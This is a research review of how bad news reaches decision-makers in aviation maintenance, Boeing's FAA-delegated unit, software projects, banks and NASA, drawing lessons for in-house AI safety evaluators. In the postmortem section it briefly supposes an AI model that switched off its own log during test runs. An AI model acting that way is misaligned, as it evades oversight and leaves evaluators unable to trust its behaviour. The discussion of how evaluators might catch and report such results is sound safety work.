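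Because surveys depend on what people remember and admit, Langer and Braithwaite sent observers to watch mechanics carry out 56 routine checks at four sites. They saw errors in 86% of cases, mostly failures to follow procedure, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Mining Maintenance Data*. Most of the errors had no consequences, but in 34% of the observations an error led to an undesirable state, for example when no one had checked part of the aircraft for damage. Mechanics may have taken more care than usual with an observer present, so the normal error rate could be higher. An airline could compare such observations with the reports its staff file, much as a hospital can compare reports with patients' records.

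### Honest errors and deliberate shortcuts

Some Australian maintenance companies imposed financial or other penalties even for honest mistakes. Others had begun to adopt what aviation calls a just culture, a policy that protects people who report honest errors and reserves punishment for reckless or deliberate acts. ATSB recommended that companies reduce the fear of reporting by stating in advance what would happen to staff who reported an error. It also recommended giving engineers regular feedback on incidents, so that reporting would seem less futile. The bureau wanted the aviation regulator to count a clear reporting policy in a company's favour. It expected these policies to increase reporting but did not test this, and could not have done so with its incident data because the researchers did not link incidents to particular companies.

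In a later review for the bureau, Hobbs concluded that many maintenance errors are symptoms of problems within the organization, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009). If he is right, punishing an engineer for a mistake may leave its cause in place and discourage others from pointing it out, which is part of the case for protecting people who report.

Deliberate shortcuts are harder to deal with. In Hobbs and Williamson's survey, 69% of respondents thought it was sometimes necessary to bend the rules to get the job done. Only 38% believed their managers discouraged shortcuts, and the rest thought managers tolerated them or didn't know. One engineer complained that managers told staff to follow procedures to the letter, but also "not to be obstructive and to use common sense".

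A policy that protects only honest errors gives little protection to an engineer who skipped a check on purpose, even if his supervisor was urging him to hurry. Yet the company needs to hear about these cases, because engineers who were involved in a problem with an aircraft's airworthiness also tended to report more shortcuts than average. The company could extend protection to shortcuts that managers tolerated, but that would make it harder to discipline careless staff. An AI company would face the same choice over an evaluator who cut a test short to meet a launch date.

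### Reviewers on Boeing's payroll

Some of the people who check Boeing's aircraft for the government are Boeing employees. Since 2009, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has authorised a unit inside Boeing to approve designs, witness tests and carry out inspections on its behalf. The unit had more than 1,000 members at the time of the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in 2024. While they do this work, the law treats them as separate from Boeing and requires them to act independently. They have formal authority, but Boeing pays them and decides on their careers.

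In November 2016, while seeking approval for its 737 MAX airliner, Boeing asked the unit's members about undue pressure, and more than 520 responded. A whistleblower later gave the results to the US House Transportation Committee, whose Democratic staff described them in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Of those who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of these (about 31% of all respondents) had experienced it in more than one situation. In comments, staff mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving both Boeing and the FAA.

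Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure, but 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to a letter from the committee's leaders, DeFazio and Larsen. The survey measured what staff perceived, not what managers did, so some of the pressure may have been ordinary deadline strain. Still, the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020).

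Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. In June 2016, Boeing engineers had asked what a faulty sensor would do and whether pilots could cope if the software activated repeatedly. The House Transportation Committee found that colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or failed to deal with them adequately. In some cases, an employee acting for the FAA raised a concern inside Boeing but did not tell the regulator, according to Business Jet Traveler. The FAA did not fully learn how MCAS worked until January 2019, after the first crash.

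High rank did not guarantee that a warning would be acted on either. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory and a retired Navy captain, wrote to the head of the 737 programme in June 2018. He warned that exhausted workers were bypassing procedures and recommended a temporary halt to production. He got a reply the next day but waited more than five weeks for a meeting. According to Pierson, when he said at the meeting that the military would stop in such circumstances, the programme head answered that the military was "not a profit-making organization". Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson retired early that August.

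Pierson had seniority and relevant experience, and he stated his concerns plainly, but he had no authority to stop the production line. His case shows that status may achieve little when a warning is expensive to act on. It does not show that listening to him would have prevented either crash, because the committee found no evidence that the problems he raised caused them.

### What Boeing and the FAA changed

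In 2019 Boeing created a safety committee on its board and had all its engineers report up to the chief engineer instead of the business units. It also launched Speak Up, an online system for confidential reports. In 2021 it separated the administration of the FAA unit from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise the unit's members. It tied some executive pay to safety, but product safety accounted for only about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022.

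Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing in a 2020 law, and the FAA's expert panel began work in March 2023. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and its unions, and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. It saw a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Executives spoke of a safety journey, but many employees did not know the purpose of the company's safety programme, and staff in all kinds of roles doubted that it would last.

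The panel found that Boeing's reorganization had made interference with the FAA unit's members less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some members said that after they raised concerns, their bosses treated them differently or made unrequested changes to their assignments. Others still reported to their old supervisors despite the new organization chart. A member's regular company supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA.

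Boeing employees distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity, and many preferred to tell their own manager about a problem. This suggests that fear did not keep them completely silent, but concerns raised in conversation did not always get into the company's safety records. When employees did file a report, a manager in their own reporting line might investigate it, and they did not always learn the outcome. Most interviewees did not understand just culture well, although Boeing had made it a focus of its safety efforts. The panel recommended extending to every site a confidential reporting programme that Boeing, a union and the FAA already ran in Washington state.

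Whether Boeing listened to its pilots could depend on which executives were in office, and some employees complained that the chief pilot lacked the standing of the chief engineer. The FAA's specialists had a similar problem. FAA staff described cases in which Boeing and FAA managers reached an agreement that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either. FAA managers could therefore overrule an employee who had resisted pressure from Boeing.

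The panel referred to "some" or "many" employees without giving percentages, so readers cannot tell from its report whether fear had declined since the 2016 survey. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the people the panel interviewed, which may have made them more guarded. Boeing did not supply figures on whether its reforms to the unit were working, and the panel concluded that the company was not tracking this.

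Boeing said it had taken important steps but had "more work to do", according to 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, and said it was tracking each one, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

In July 2026, the FAA again allowed Boeing to certify the safety of its own planes (Werner, 2026, *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe*). That November, the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how well the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, partly because of recent reports of shortcomings and a panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024 (Focal News, 2026, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens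 Audit*). The regulator also kept some direct control by requiring Boeing to complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from a new 737 production line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

### How far the comparison with AI evaluators holds

An in-house AI evaluator, like a member of the Boeing unit that acts for the FAA, checks the products of the company that pays and promotes her. But she has less outside support than aviation staff do, because she needs no licence and acts only for her employer. Aircraft engineers need a licence to certify maintenance work and must keep records of it. Members of the Boeing unit act for a regulator that can ground a fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX in March 2019.

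These safeguards leave gaps even in aviation. Licensed engineers sign for work they haven't checked, and unlicensed people may do that work. ATSB's *Part 145 organisation's aircraft maintenance engineer qualifications* records a confidential allegation from 2025 that an Australian operator was using apprentices with no recognised qualifications. The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX but lacked information that Boeing's engineers had.

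AI evaluators have fewer protections than the members of Boeing's unit, but they don't necessarily face more pressure. Managers have a reason to pressure the unit's members because the company needs their approval. If an evaluator can only advise, managers can overrule her, so she might feel less pressure than the unit's members but see less point in reporting what she finds. A survey of AI evaluators modelled on Boeing's would therefore need to cover whether their findings had ever changed a decision, as well as whether anyone had pressured them.

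Mechanics also have clearer standards to appeal to. A mechanic who finds the wrong bolt in a windscreen can point to the manual, and his status matters little. An AI evaluator has no manual for interpreting three odd results in forty test runs, so her colleagues may judge her warning partly by her standing. The Boeing engineers who questioned MCAS in 2016 were in a position closer to the evaluator's, because they were predicting how pilots would react to a failure that had not yet happened.

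## Why does bad news about software fail to reach the people who decide?

Software companies have more in common with AI developers than hospitals or airlines do. They hire many of the same engineers and work to release dates that managers have already promised. Unfinished software is also hard to inspect, so executives depend on staff to tell them how a project is going.

Marriott, Hilton, Budget Rent-a-Car and a computing firm, AMRIS, tried to build a reservation system together, called CONFIRM, which failed at a cost of $125 million. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) recounts that senior managers said the true state of the project surprised them and blamed employees for not disclosing it in time. Managers in that position have an obvious reason to say that nobody told them, but according to *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park,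 2007), several team members apparently knew about the problems and kept them quiet.

Psychologists call this reluctance the "mum effect". Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser coined the term in 1970, after a laboratory experiment in which people were less willing to pass on bad news than good. They later suggested that people keep quiet to protect themselves, to spare the recipient, or because they think silence is expected. An evaluator might therefore soften a finding out of sympathy for a colleague who has spent a year on the model, even if she has nothing to fear from him.

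### Three decisions before anyone speaks

H. Jeff Smith and Mark Keil explained the mum effect in software with a model taken from research on whistle-blowing. In the model, someone who already knows about a problem first decides whether it ought to be reported, then whether reporting it is her responsibility, and finally whether she is willing to do it.

The evaluator with three odd runs in forty could fail to report them at any of these points. She might dismiss the runs as noise, or assume that the engineer who maintains the test system will mention them. Or she might accept that reporting them is her job but not want to face the head of product two days before a launch. A written threshold for reportable results would help her judge whether the runs matter, and naming the person who must report them would help establish whose job it is, but neither would make the conversation easier.

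The model has had mixed success in experiments. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, varied how much damage a failed project would do and how badly people on it had behaved. Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the experiment almost exactly. They confirmed that people who thought bad news ought to be reported felt more responsible for reporting it, at least inside the organization. But people who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, the opposite of the original result. People who saw a project as riskier were also not reliably more likely to think its state ought to be reported.

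### Fault, deadlines and climate

Park tested the model with students. In one experiment, 159 of them read a scenario in which they had found serious defects in software their company had promised to a customer. The defects were either in their own work or in an outside supplier's, and delivery was either one month or twelve months away. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to tell their boss.

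Students were more willing to report bad news when they could blame the supplier. In the model, an increase of one standard deviation in how easily they could blame the supplier was associated with an increase of about 0.26 standard deviations in willingness, or roughly 0.4 points on the scale. (The dissertation labels the fault scale inconsistently, and this paragraph follows Park's own reading.) The same increase in perceived urgency was associated with about half as large a rise in willingness. Urgency worked only indirectly, by making students more likely to think that the boss should know and that telling him was their responsibility.

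A tight deadline encouraged reporting, but the defects in the story would themselves delay delivery if nobody fixed them, so silence could not protect the schedule for long. A dangerous ability does not stop an AI model from working, so an evaluator who keeps quiet about one may well save the launch date. Deadline pressure could therefore discourage her from reporting it.

The results fit the three-step model only loosely. If people went from "the boss should know" to "I will tell him" only by way of "it is my responsibility", the correlation between the first and last steps should have been about 0.30 (0.61 × 0.49), but it was 0.66. Many students may have skipped the middle step, or they may have given similar answers to questions that sounded alike. The analysis also used students' impressions of urgency and fault rather than which version of the story each had read, so it loses some of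 the protection against confounding that random assignment gives.

Another of Park's experiments looked at the organization. In this one, 250 students read about a small bug in a contractor's part of a project. The story varied three things about the company:

- whether it had formal channels for bad news and involved staff in decisions
- whether the project manager welcomed bad news
- whether the top managers resembled the student in ethnicity, age and gender.

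All three affected what Park calls the climate of silence, a sense that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. The manager's attitude had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.48, compared with 0.18 for resemblance and 0.14 for channels and shared decisions. The full model implies that students with a welcoming manager were about 0.64 standard deviations more willing to report the bug than those with a hostile one, while formal channels and shared decisions made a difference of only about 0.19. A company that sets up a reporting system but leaves a hostile manager in charge may not hear much more bad news than before.

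The climate questions also allow a rough comparison of futility with fear. Students' willingness to speak up correlated more strongly with their belief that it would be worth the effort (0.65) than with their belief that it would be safe for their careers (0.38). Fear might well matter more to people with real careers to lose.

In another of Park's scenarios, participants read that they had found a serious bug, that their company had fired people for reporting such news, and that nobody would ever know if they kept quiet. Their average willingness to report was still about 5.5 out of 7, which shows how hard it is to frighten people with a written story. Employees who had watched colleagues lose their jobs would probably be more cautious. The differences between versions of a story are therefore more informative than the overall level of willingness, although they still reflect only what people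 said they would do.

### Auditors whose warnings went nowhere

Mark Keil and Daniel Robey interviewed information systems auditors, who are paid to check a company's software projects and report bad news, and found that even they sometimes kept quiet to protect their careers. Internal auditors ran a greater personal risk than outside ones because they depended more on the company. Others did speak up, but managers ignored them (Keil and Robey called this the "deaf effect"), and a few lost their jobs.

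According to *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear* (Sarens and Nuijten, 2016), Keil and Robey suggested that auditors' success might depend on the organization's size, managers' past commitment to auditing and the auditors' independence. Sarens and Nuijten collected 11 more cases and distinguished managers who did not hear a warning from those who ignored it and those who overruled it. The auditors chose the cases and gave only their own side. Some of the managers who overruled them may have had good reasons.

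Sarens and Nuijten also describe an earlier experiment in which an auditor's credibility, including whether he had a reputation for crying wolf, affected whether people heeded him. Managers may therefore take a safety team's warnings less seriously if it escalates every ambiguous result. But if the team waits for certainty, it will keep its reputation and miss some real dangers.

*Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* describes an experiment that tried to separate the effect of managers' trust in an auditor from the effect of top management's support for him. Accounting students at a Belgian university imagined that they owned a prestigious software project at an insurance company. An internal auditor, Mr Johnson, had found serious problems and recommended changing course. In some versions, project managers saw him as a trusted partner, and in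 others as an opponent. The versions also varied in whether the executive board personally followed up on auditors' recommendations or ignored them.

The researchers had 78 usable answers. Whether Mr Johnson was a partner or an opponent explained about 16% of the variation in students' readiness to carry on regardless, and students listened to him more when he was a partner. The board's support explained almost none of the variation. Support seemed to help when he was an opponent and backfire when he was a partner, but this pattern explained only 4% of the variation and could easily disappear in a larger sample.

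The result suggests that a safety team may gain more from the trust of the people it warns than from the chief executive's visible support. But the story's wording came close to an instruction to the students, because it labeled the opponent "NOT TO BE TRUSTED" in capital letters. It also left out whether his earlier warnings had been right. The students had about three months of work experience on average, and a real project owner might worry more about defying the board.

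Auditors can also change how they word a warning. In *Can nudging with descriptive norms help internal auditors stop runaway information systems*, Nuijten, Verbraak-Kolevska and Keil ran two experiments in which the auditor's message cited what other people usually do (a descriptive norm). This made managers less likely to ignore the warning by changing what they thought others expected. A good relationship with the auditor worked in the same way.

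The project sponsor's rank matters as well as the messenger's. Summarizing 14 studies in *Yes Men*, Keil writes that people were less willing to report a project's true state if a senior manager had conceived the project and repeatedly championed it. A company's most important AI model is likely to have that kind of sponsor. Raising the safety team's rank would not remove this problem if the project's champion still ranked higher.

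### Misleading an auditor without lying

Most of the experiments treat reporting as a choice between speaking up and staying silent, but a report can also be accurate and still mislead. Keil and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of status reports on high-risk software projects are biased, with optimistic bias twice as common as pessimistic bias. The estimate comes from a simulation based on the opinions of a few experts and 56 project managers, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

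Keil and colleagues interviewed 95 people in a study of nine software projects in one US state's government. An independent board oversaw the projects and had formal authority, because the state could not release money for a large project unless the board certified it. When the researchers chose the nine projects, the board rated eight green, its best rating, and one yellow. The researchers found misreporting in eight of the nine projects.

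Few of the tactics involved an outright lie. One supervisor knew his project could not train its users by the deadline. He sent the board figures that would have shown this to a careful reader, but did not list it as a risk. Managers of another project removed features from each release so they could still deliver something on the promised date. A third team declared its project complete with 31 days of work left, then moved that work into later phases too small for the board to oversee. Some agencies reportedly split projects to keep each one below a $500,000 threshold for oversight.

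An AI company could similarly put a worrying result in an appendix without discussing it, or call a new model a minor update that needs no new tests. An auditor who only checks whether each statement in a system card is true would miss both.

On the project the researchers examined most closely, the board and the staff had come to distrust each other. Managers resented hostile questions at public meetings and began to answer only what the board asked. The auditors took this for incompetence or deceit and asked for more information, and the managers became even more guarded. One manager said the public criticism made agencies "start hiding things". Another, who had a reputation for integrity, resubmitted an old plan unchanged, reportedly on orders from above. He lost his reporting duties soon after auditors questioned it.

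Keil and colleagues saw the full cycle in five projects and parts of it in others. They conclude that more scrutiny can produce more misreporting. The interviews make this plausible but can't establish it, because the study included no projects without auditors, where misreporting might have been even more common. Staff on the one project without misreporting had spent time with the auditors agreeing on expectations. But the auditors also attended that project's monthly steering meetings, so closer observation may also have helped.

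### Reviews without blame

After a serious incident, Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, write a "blameless postmortem", an account of what happened, what harm it did, what caused it and what they will change. They avoid blaming anyone because they assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. If an engineer deleted live data with a mistyped command, the reviewers would ask why the tool accepted the command without a warning.

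Teams decide in advance which events require a postmortem, such as any data loss, an outage longer than a set limit, or a failure that automatic monitoring missed. Experienced engineers review the draft, and the team then shares it widely so others can avoid the same mistake.

In terms of Smith and Keil's model, the criteria set in advance determine whether an incident ought to be reported, so no one has to decide under pressure. The promise not to blame anyone makes people more willing to describe their own part in the incident. This approach resembles the "just culture" that some airlines have adopted, and it has the same difficulty handling deliberate misconduct.

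An outage is easy to notice, however, because customers complain. Nobody outside the company would notice that a model had switched off its log in three test runs, so the company would review the incident only if its criteria included such results. The people who write the criteria therefore strongly influence what the company learns. Google's account of its practice describes how the reviews work but does not compare similar teams with and without them.

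### What surveys of software culture can show

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organizations into three types by how they handle information.

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Personal power | Rules and departments | The organization's goals |
| Treatment of people who bring bad news | Managers punish them | Managers neglect them | Managers train them to do it |
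| Responsibility | People avoid it | Each person keeps to a narrow share | People share it |
| Response to failure | Find a scapegoat | Apply the rules | Find out why |

DORA, a research programme that is now part of Google, has used Westrum's typology in its surveys of software professionals. Respondents rate statements about their workplace, such as whether people get punished for reporting failures. They also report how often their teams release software, how often a release goes wrong and how quickly they recover. DORA has repeatedly found that people who describe a more generative culture also report better performance.

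This correlation is evidence against the idea that an open culture must slow a company down. It can't show that the culture causes the performance, because success may make people more relaxed about failure, and good managers may produce both an open culture and strong performance. The same person usually rates the culture and the results, so someone who likes her job may rate both generously. Open teams may also record more of their failures, as Edmondson's open hospital units seemed to, in which case the survey would understate the benefits of openness.

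Google's Project Aristotle, an internal study of 180 of its engineering and sales teams, reached a similar conclusion about smaller groups. The researchers found that how team members worked together mattered more than who they were, and ranked psychological safety as the most important factor. They judged teams by sales results and by ratings from executives, team leaders and members. Google published a summary of the findings but not the data, so outsiders cannot check how large the effect was.

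DORA and Project Aristotle both measured team performance, but not how much of what a team knows reaches the people above it. A team can be very open internally and still tell outsiders little. On the state project that could not train its users in time, the supervisor and the project manager both knew the deadline was impossible but did not tell the board.

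## Does giving a risk department more rank change what an organization does?

An employee may hesitate to report a problem because her whole department has little status. A company can try to change that by promoting the department's head, paying him more or having him report to the board. American banks took many of these steps between the mid-1990s and the 2008 financial crisis. They had to disclose some of the details, so researchers could compare banks whose risk departments had different standing. But the researchers measured how much money the banks lost, not what their risk managers reported.

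### How to measure a risk officer's standing

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The researchers used the companies' filings for 1994 to 2009 to build an index of how strong and independent each one's risk management was. Four of the index's six parts concern the chief risk officer, who is in charge of risk across the whole company, and the other two concern the board committee that oversees risk.

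| Part of the index | Average over all banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 81% of cases |
| The risk officer is an executive officer | 40% |
| The risk officer is among the five highest-paid executives | 21% |
| The risk officer's pay, without shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| An independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 31% of cases |
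| The risk committee meets more often than average | 44% |

The weights came from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weights that best capture the variation the six parts share, so nobody had to decide how much each part matters. However, these weights depend on which features tend to occur together, not on which ones reduce risk.

The pay ratio is the most direct attempt to measure status. If the chief executive earns $5 million and the risk officer $1.5 million, the ratio is 0.3. But companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and risk officers were in that group in only about a fifth of cases. For the others, the researchers mostly assumed the risk officer earned slightly less than the fifth-highest-paid executive. Most of the ratios are therefore estimates, and may reflect how a bank paid its senior executives in general more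 than anything specific to its risk officer.

### Smaller losses on the worst days

The main outcome was tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli define as the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 or 13 days. That loss averaged 4.7%.

Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had less tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. A difference of one standard deviation in the index was associated with about 11% less tail risk. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference was associated with 5% less tail risk when comparing different banks, and 13% less when comparing each bank with itself in other years. A 13% reduction would lower the average loss on a bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

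It is less clear how the banks with strong risk departments avoided losses. Their risk managers may have kept them away from the mortgage securities that set off the crisis. An earlier version of the paper (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) reported that these banks held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. In the later version, the link with mortgage securities was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the biggest banks' very large holdings, and the link with derivatives trading wasn't significant either.

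### Cautious banks may appoint strong risk officers

A strong risk department may make a bank more cautious, but cautious banks may also be more likely to create one. Suppose that 50 cautious banks lose 4% on their worst days, 50 aggressive banks lose 6%, and risk departments have no effect. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the aggressive ones have strong departments, banks with strong departments will lose 4.4% on average and the rest 5.6%. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that strong departments prevent losses.

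The opposite bias is possible too, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more need of a strong department. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks with bigger derivatives operations and less capital did have a higher index. This pattern would hide some of the benefit of a strong department.

To see which pattern was more common, the researchers looked at what banks did after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. The banks with the largest losses did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks did, and their index remained lower in the following decade. Banks seem to have lasting attitudes to risk, which makes the first bias a real concern.

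Comparing each bank with itself over time controls for any attitude that stays the same. If lasting caution explained the whole association, the association should have disappeared in this comparison, but it grew. The comparison doesn't control for changes in attitude, which might happen if a new chief executive sold risky assets and promoted the risk officer in the same year.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by predicting each bank's index from changes that other banks of similar size had made between 1998 and 2000. A change of attitude at the bank itself could not have caused those changes. They again found that a higher index went with lower tail risk. The method assumes that what similar banks did affected a bank's later losses only through its own risk department. That is doubtful, because banks of similar size face many of the same regulators, competitors and opportunities.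 The prediction was also rather weak for the longer period, with an F-statistic of 9.2, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. The researchers say that the two explanations are very hard to separate and conclude only that changes of attitude cannot account for the whole result.

Even if the index does reduce losses, the risk officer's rank may not be the reason. When the researchers separated the risk officer's pay ratio from the quality of the board's oversight, a higher ratio went with higher profits during the crisis. Lower tail risk and fewer bad loans went mainly with a risk committee that met often and included someone with financial experience. Over the longer period, only the pay ratio was linked to tail risk when the researchers compared different banks, and neither measure was linked to it when they compared each bank with itself at different times.

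### Whom the risk officer reports to

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined rank and reporting lines separately. It used 2006 data on 372 American banks and compared their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. In about one bank in eight, the chief risk officer sat on the executive board. Shares in these banks did no better than shares in the others, losing 38.5% on average compared with 37.9%.

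The reporting line seemed to matter much more. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board of directors had returns about 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. Aebi and colleagues argue that a chief executive who wants growth may not give risk enough attention, so the risk officer and chief executive should rank equally and both report to the board.

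However, the data on reporting lines cover only 85 banks. Seven of these had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. The gap of about 52 points between the two groups therefore depends on 13 banks, in an analysis with 16 explanatory variables, so one or two unusual banks could have changed it a lot. The gap also seems too large for reporting lines alone to explain.

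Aebi and colleagues measured governance before the crisis, so the losses cannot have caused the reporting lines. But a bank that lets its risk officer report directly to the board may also be more careful in other ways, and they acknowledge that they had no valid way to rule this out. They checked whether banks that had suffered in 1998 explained the result, and the result held up.

The same analysis suggests that a risk committee is of little use if it seldom meets. Having a committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each meeting in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. By these figures, a committee would have had to meet at least seven times a year for its bank to do better than one without a committee, and the average committee met about four times.

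### When the law created the post

The Dodd-Frank Act, a US law passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, came closer to an experiment. It required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also appoint a chief risk officer. Many banks already met these requirements, but others had to make changes whether or not they had become more cautious.

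*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared the change in risk at banks that had to create a committee or post with the change at banks that already had one. If risk fell equally in both groups, the new committees and posts probably made no difference. The paper also compared banks just above a size threshold with banks just below it.

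The researchers later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the rest. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction. The results therefore show almost no sign that the requirement reduced risk and a slight sign that it increased risk. However, the versions overlap too much to count as separate tests, and the many other changes in regulation could have hidden a modest effect.

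This result doesn't contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's, because the law did not specify the risk officer's pay or number of staff, and a bank could appoint someone and then ignore him. The law also required the risk officer to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, so the study could not test whether reporting only to the board works better. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hines and Peters, which concluded that the risk committees financial institutions voluntarily set up between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic.

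### Why losses are a poor guide to reporting

A bank can lose money even when its risk managers report everything they know. David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, tried to alert senior managers to the dangers of subprime loans but could not restrain them, according to Ellul and Yerramilli. A study of this kind would count Freddie Mac's losses against its risk department, although the warning reached the people who could act on it. A bank can also avoid losses without any report, for example if traders take fewer risks because they expect someone to check.

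Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted how often banks used the word "risk" in their annual reports to the US securities regulator. The average rose from 170 times in 2005 to 322 in 2015. Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* reports that the increase was unrelated to the new committees and risk officers. The count is also a crude measure of disclosure, because a bank can mention risk often without disclosing a specific problem.

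The bank studies are at best indirect evidence about AI companies. They suggest which arrangements might lead an organization to act on its risk department's advice, but not which would make its system cards more candid.

### NASA's safety staff

Investigators of the two space shuttle disasters had a detailed record of who said what to whom, which the banking researchers lacked. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning, because rubber seals in the boosters might fail in the cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

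The presidential commission that investigated the accident titled one chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, its members realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference about the seals, and none sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

The commission found that NASA had cut its safety staff at headquarters and at the centre that managed the boosters while launching more shuttles. At two of its centres, safety offices answered to the organizations whose work they were supposed to check. The commission recommended an independent safety office with enough staff and direct authority over safety throughout NASA. The office's head would report to the agency's administrator. NASA set up the office and gave its head the senior rank of associate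 administrator.

In January 2003, insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth two weeks later, again killing seven people. The earlier commission had intended the associate administrator to carry out safety work, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that year that the associate administrator was responsible only for safety policy and advice. The shuttle's safety organizations depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding, which made it harder for them to give independent advice. The board also found them chronically understaffed.

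This time safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam, but according to the board, they went along with the analysis instead of questioning it independently. NASA had raised the rank of its most senior safety official, but it had not given safety staff enough independence or resources to make much use of that rank or their place in the meetings.

Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the team that assessed the foam strike, pressed for photographs of the wing through his own part of NASA. After shuttle managers decided not to get them, he wrote but did not send an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He later told ABC News that he was "too low down" in the organization to confront the head of the mission management team. Rocha was not on the safety staff, but his case suggests that a respected safety office could take up the concerns of people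 who feel unable to go higher themselves.

Both investigations worked backwards from a disaster, so they were likely to find faults in any organization they examined. NASA flew 87 shuttle missions between the two accidents without losing a crew, under much the same safety arrangements that the Columbia board criticised. The investigators could show that safety staff had been absent or passive, but not that a stronger safety office would have stopped the Challenger launch or obtained the photographs of Columbia's wing.

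### Influence without a promotion

Some risk managers become influential without any change in their formal position. Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015), in *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?*, followed risk managers at two British banks for five years to see how they got the attention of decision-makers. One way was to build and maintain personal connections with them. Another was to adopt, use and reshape risk-management tools, which the researchers call "toolmaking".

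Hall and colleagues describe a kind of market inside each bank, where experts compete to give managers useful information. They argue that earlier research focused too much on organizational structure and personal connections and too little on tools. In this account, a risk manager gains influence when decision makers come to rely on something she has made, and can lose it to another expert whose information they find more useful, whether or not her title changes.

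An AI safety team might gain influence in this way if product managers used its summary of test results to plan their releases. The managers would have a reason to ask about three odd runs in forty, and the evaluator would not have to push for a place in a launch meeting. However, the study covers only two banks and is about influence, so it cannot show whether the more influential risk managers gave better warnings. Managers may also prefer a tool that covers their questions and omits unwelcome ones.

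### The price of being close to the decision

Risk managers who want to stay influential have a reason to soften their findings. An evaluator who has delayed two launches over false alarms may fear being left out of the next meeting and describe a worrying result as minor, even if nobody has threatened her. Anette Mikes asks in the subtitle of *Risk Management at Crunch Time* whether bank risk officers are "compliance champions or business partners".

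The best evidence that giving risk managers more rank can increase risk-taking comes from banks' use of derivatives. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that banks greatly increased their holdings of new and risky derivatives after they appointed chief risk officers. They suggest that many of the risk officers arrived aiming for the highest return for a given amount of risk, and saw derivatives as a good way to get it. They also suggest that other managers may have felt freer to take risks because the bank had done something responsible by appointing a risk officer, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

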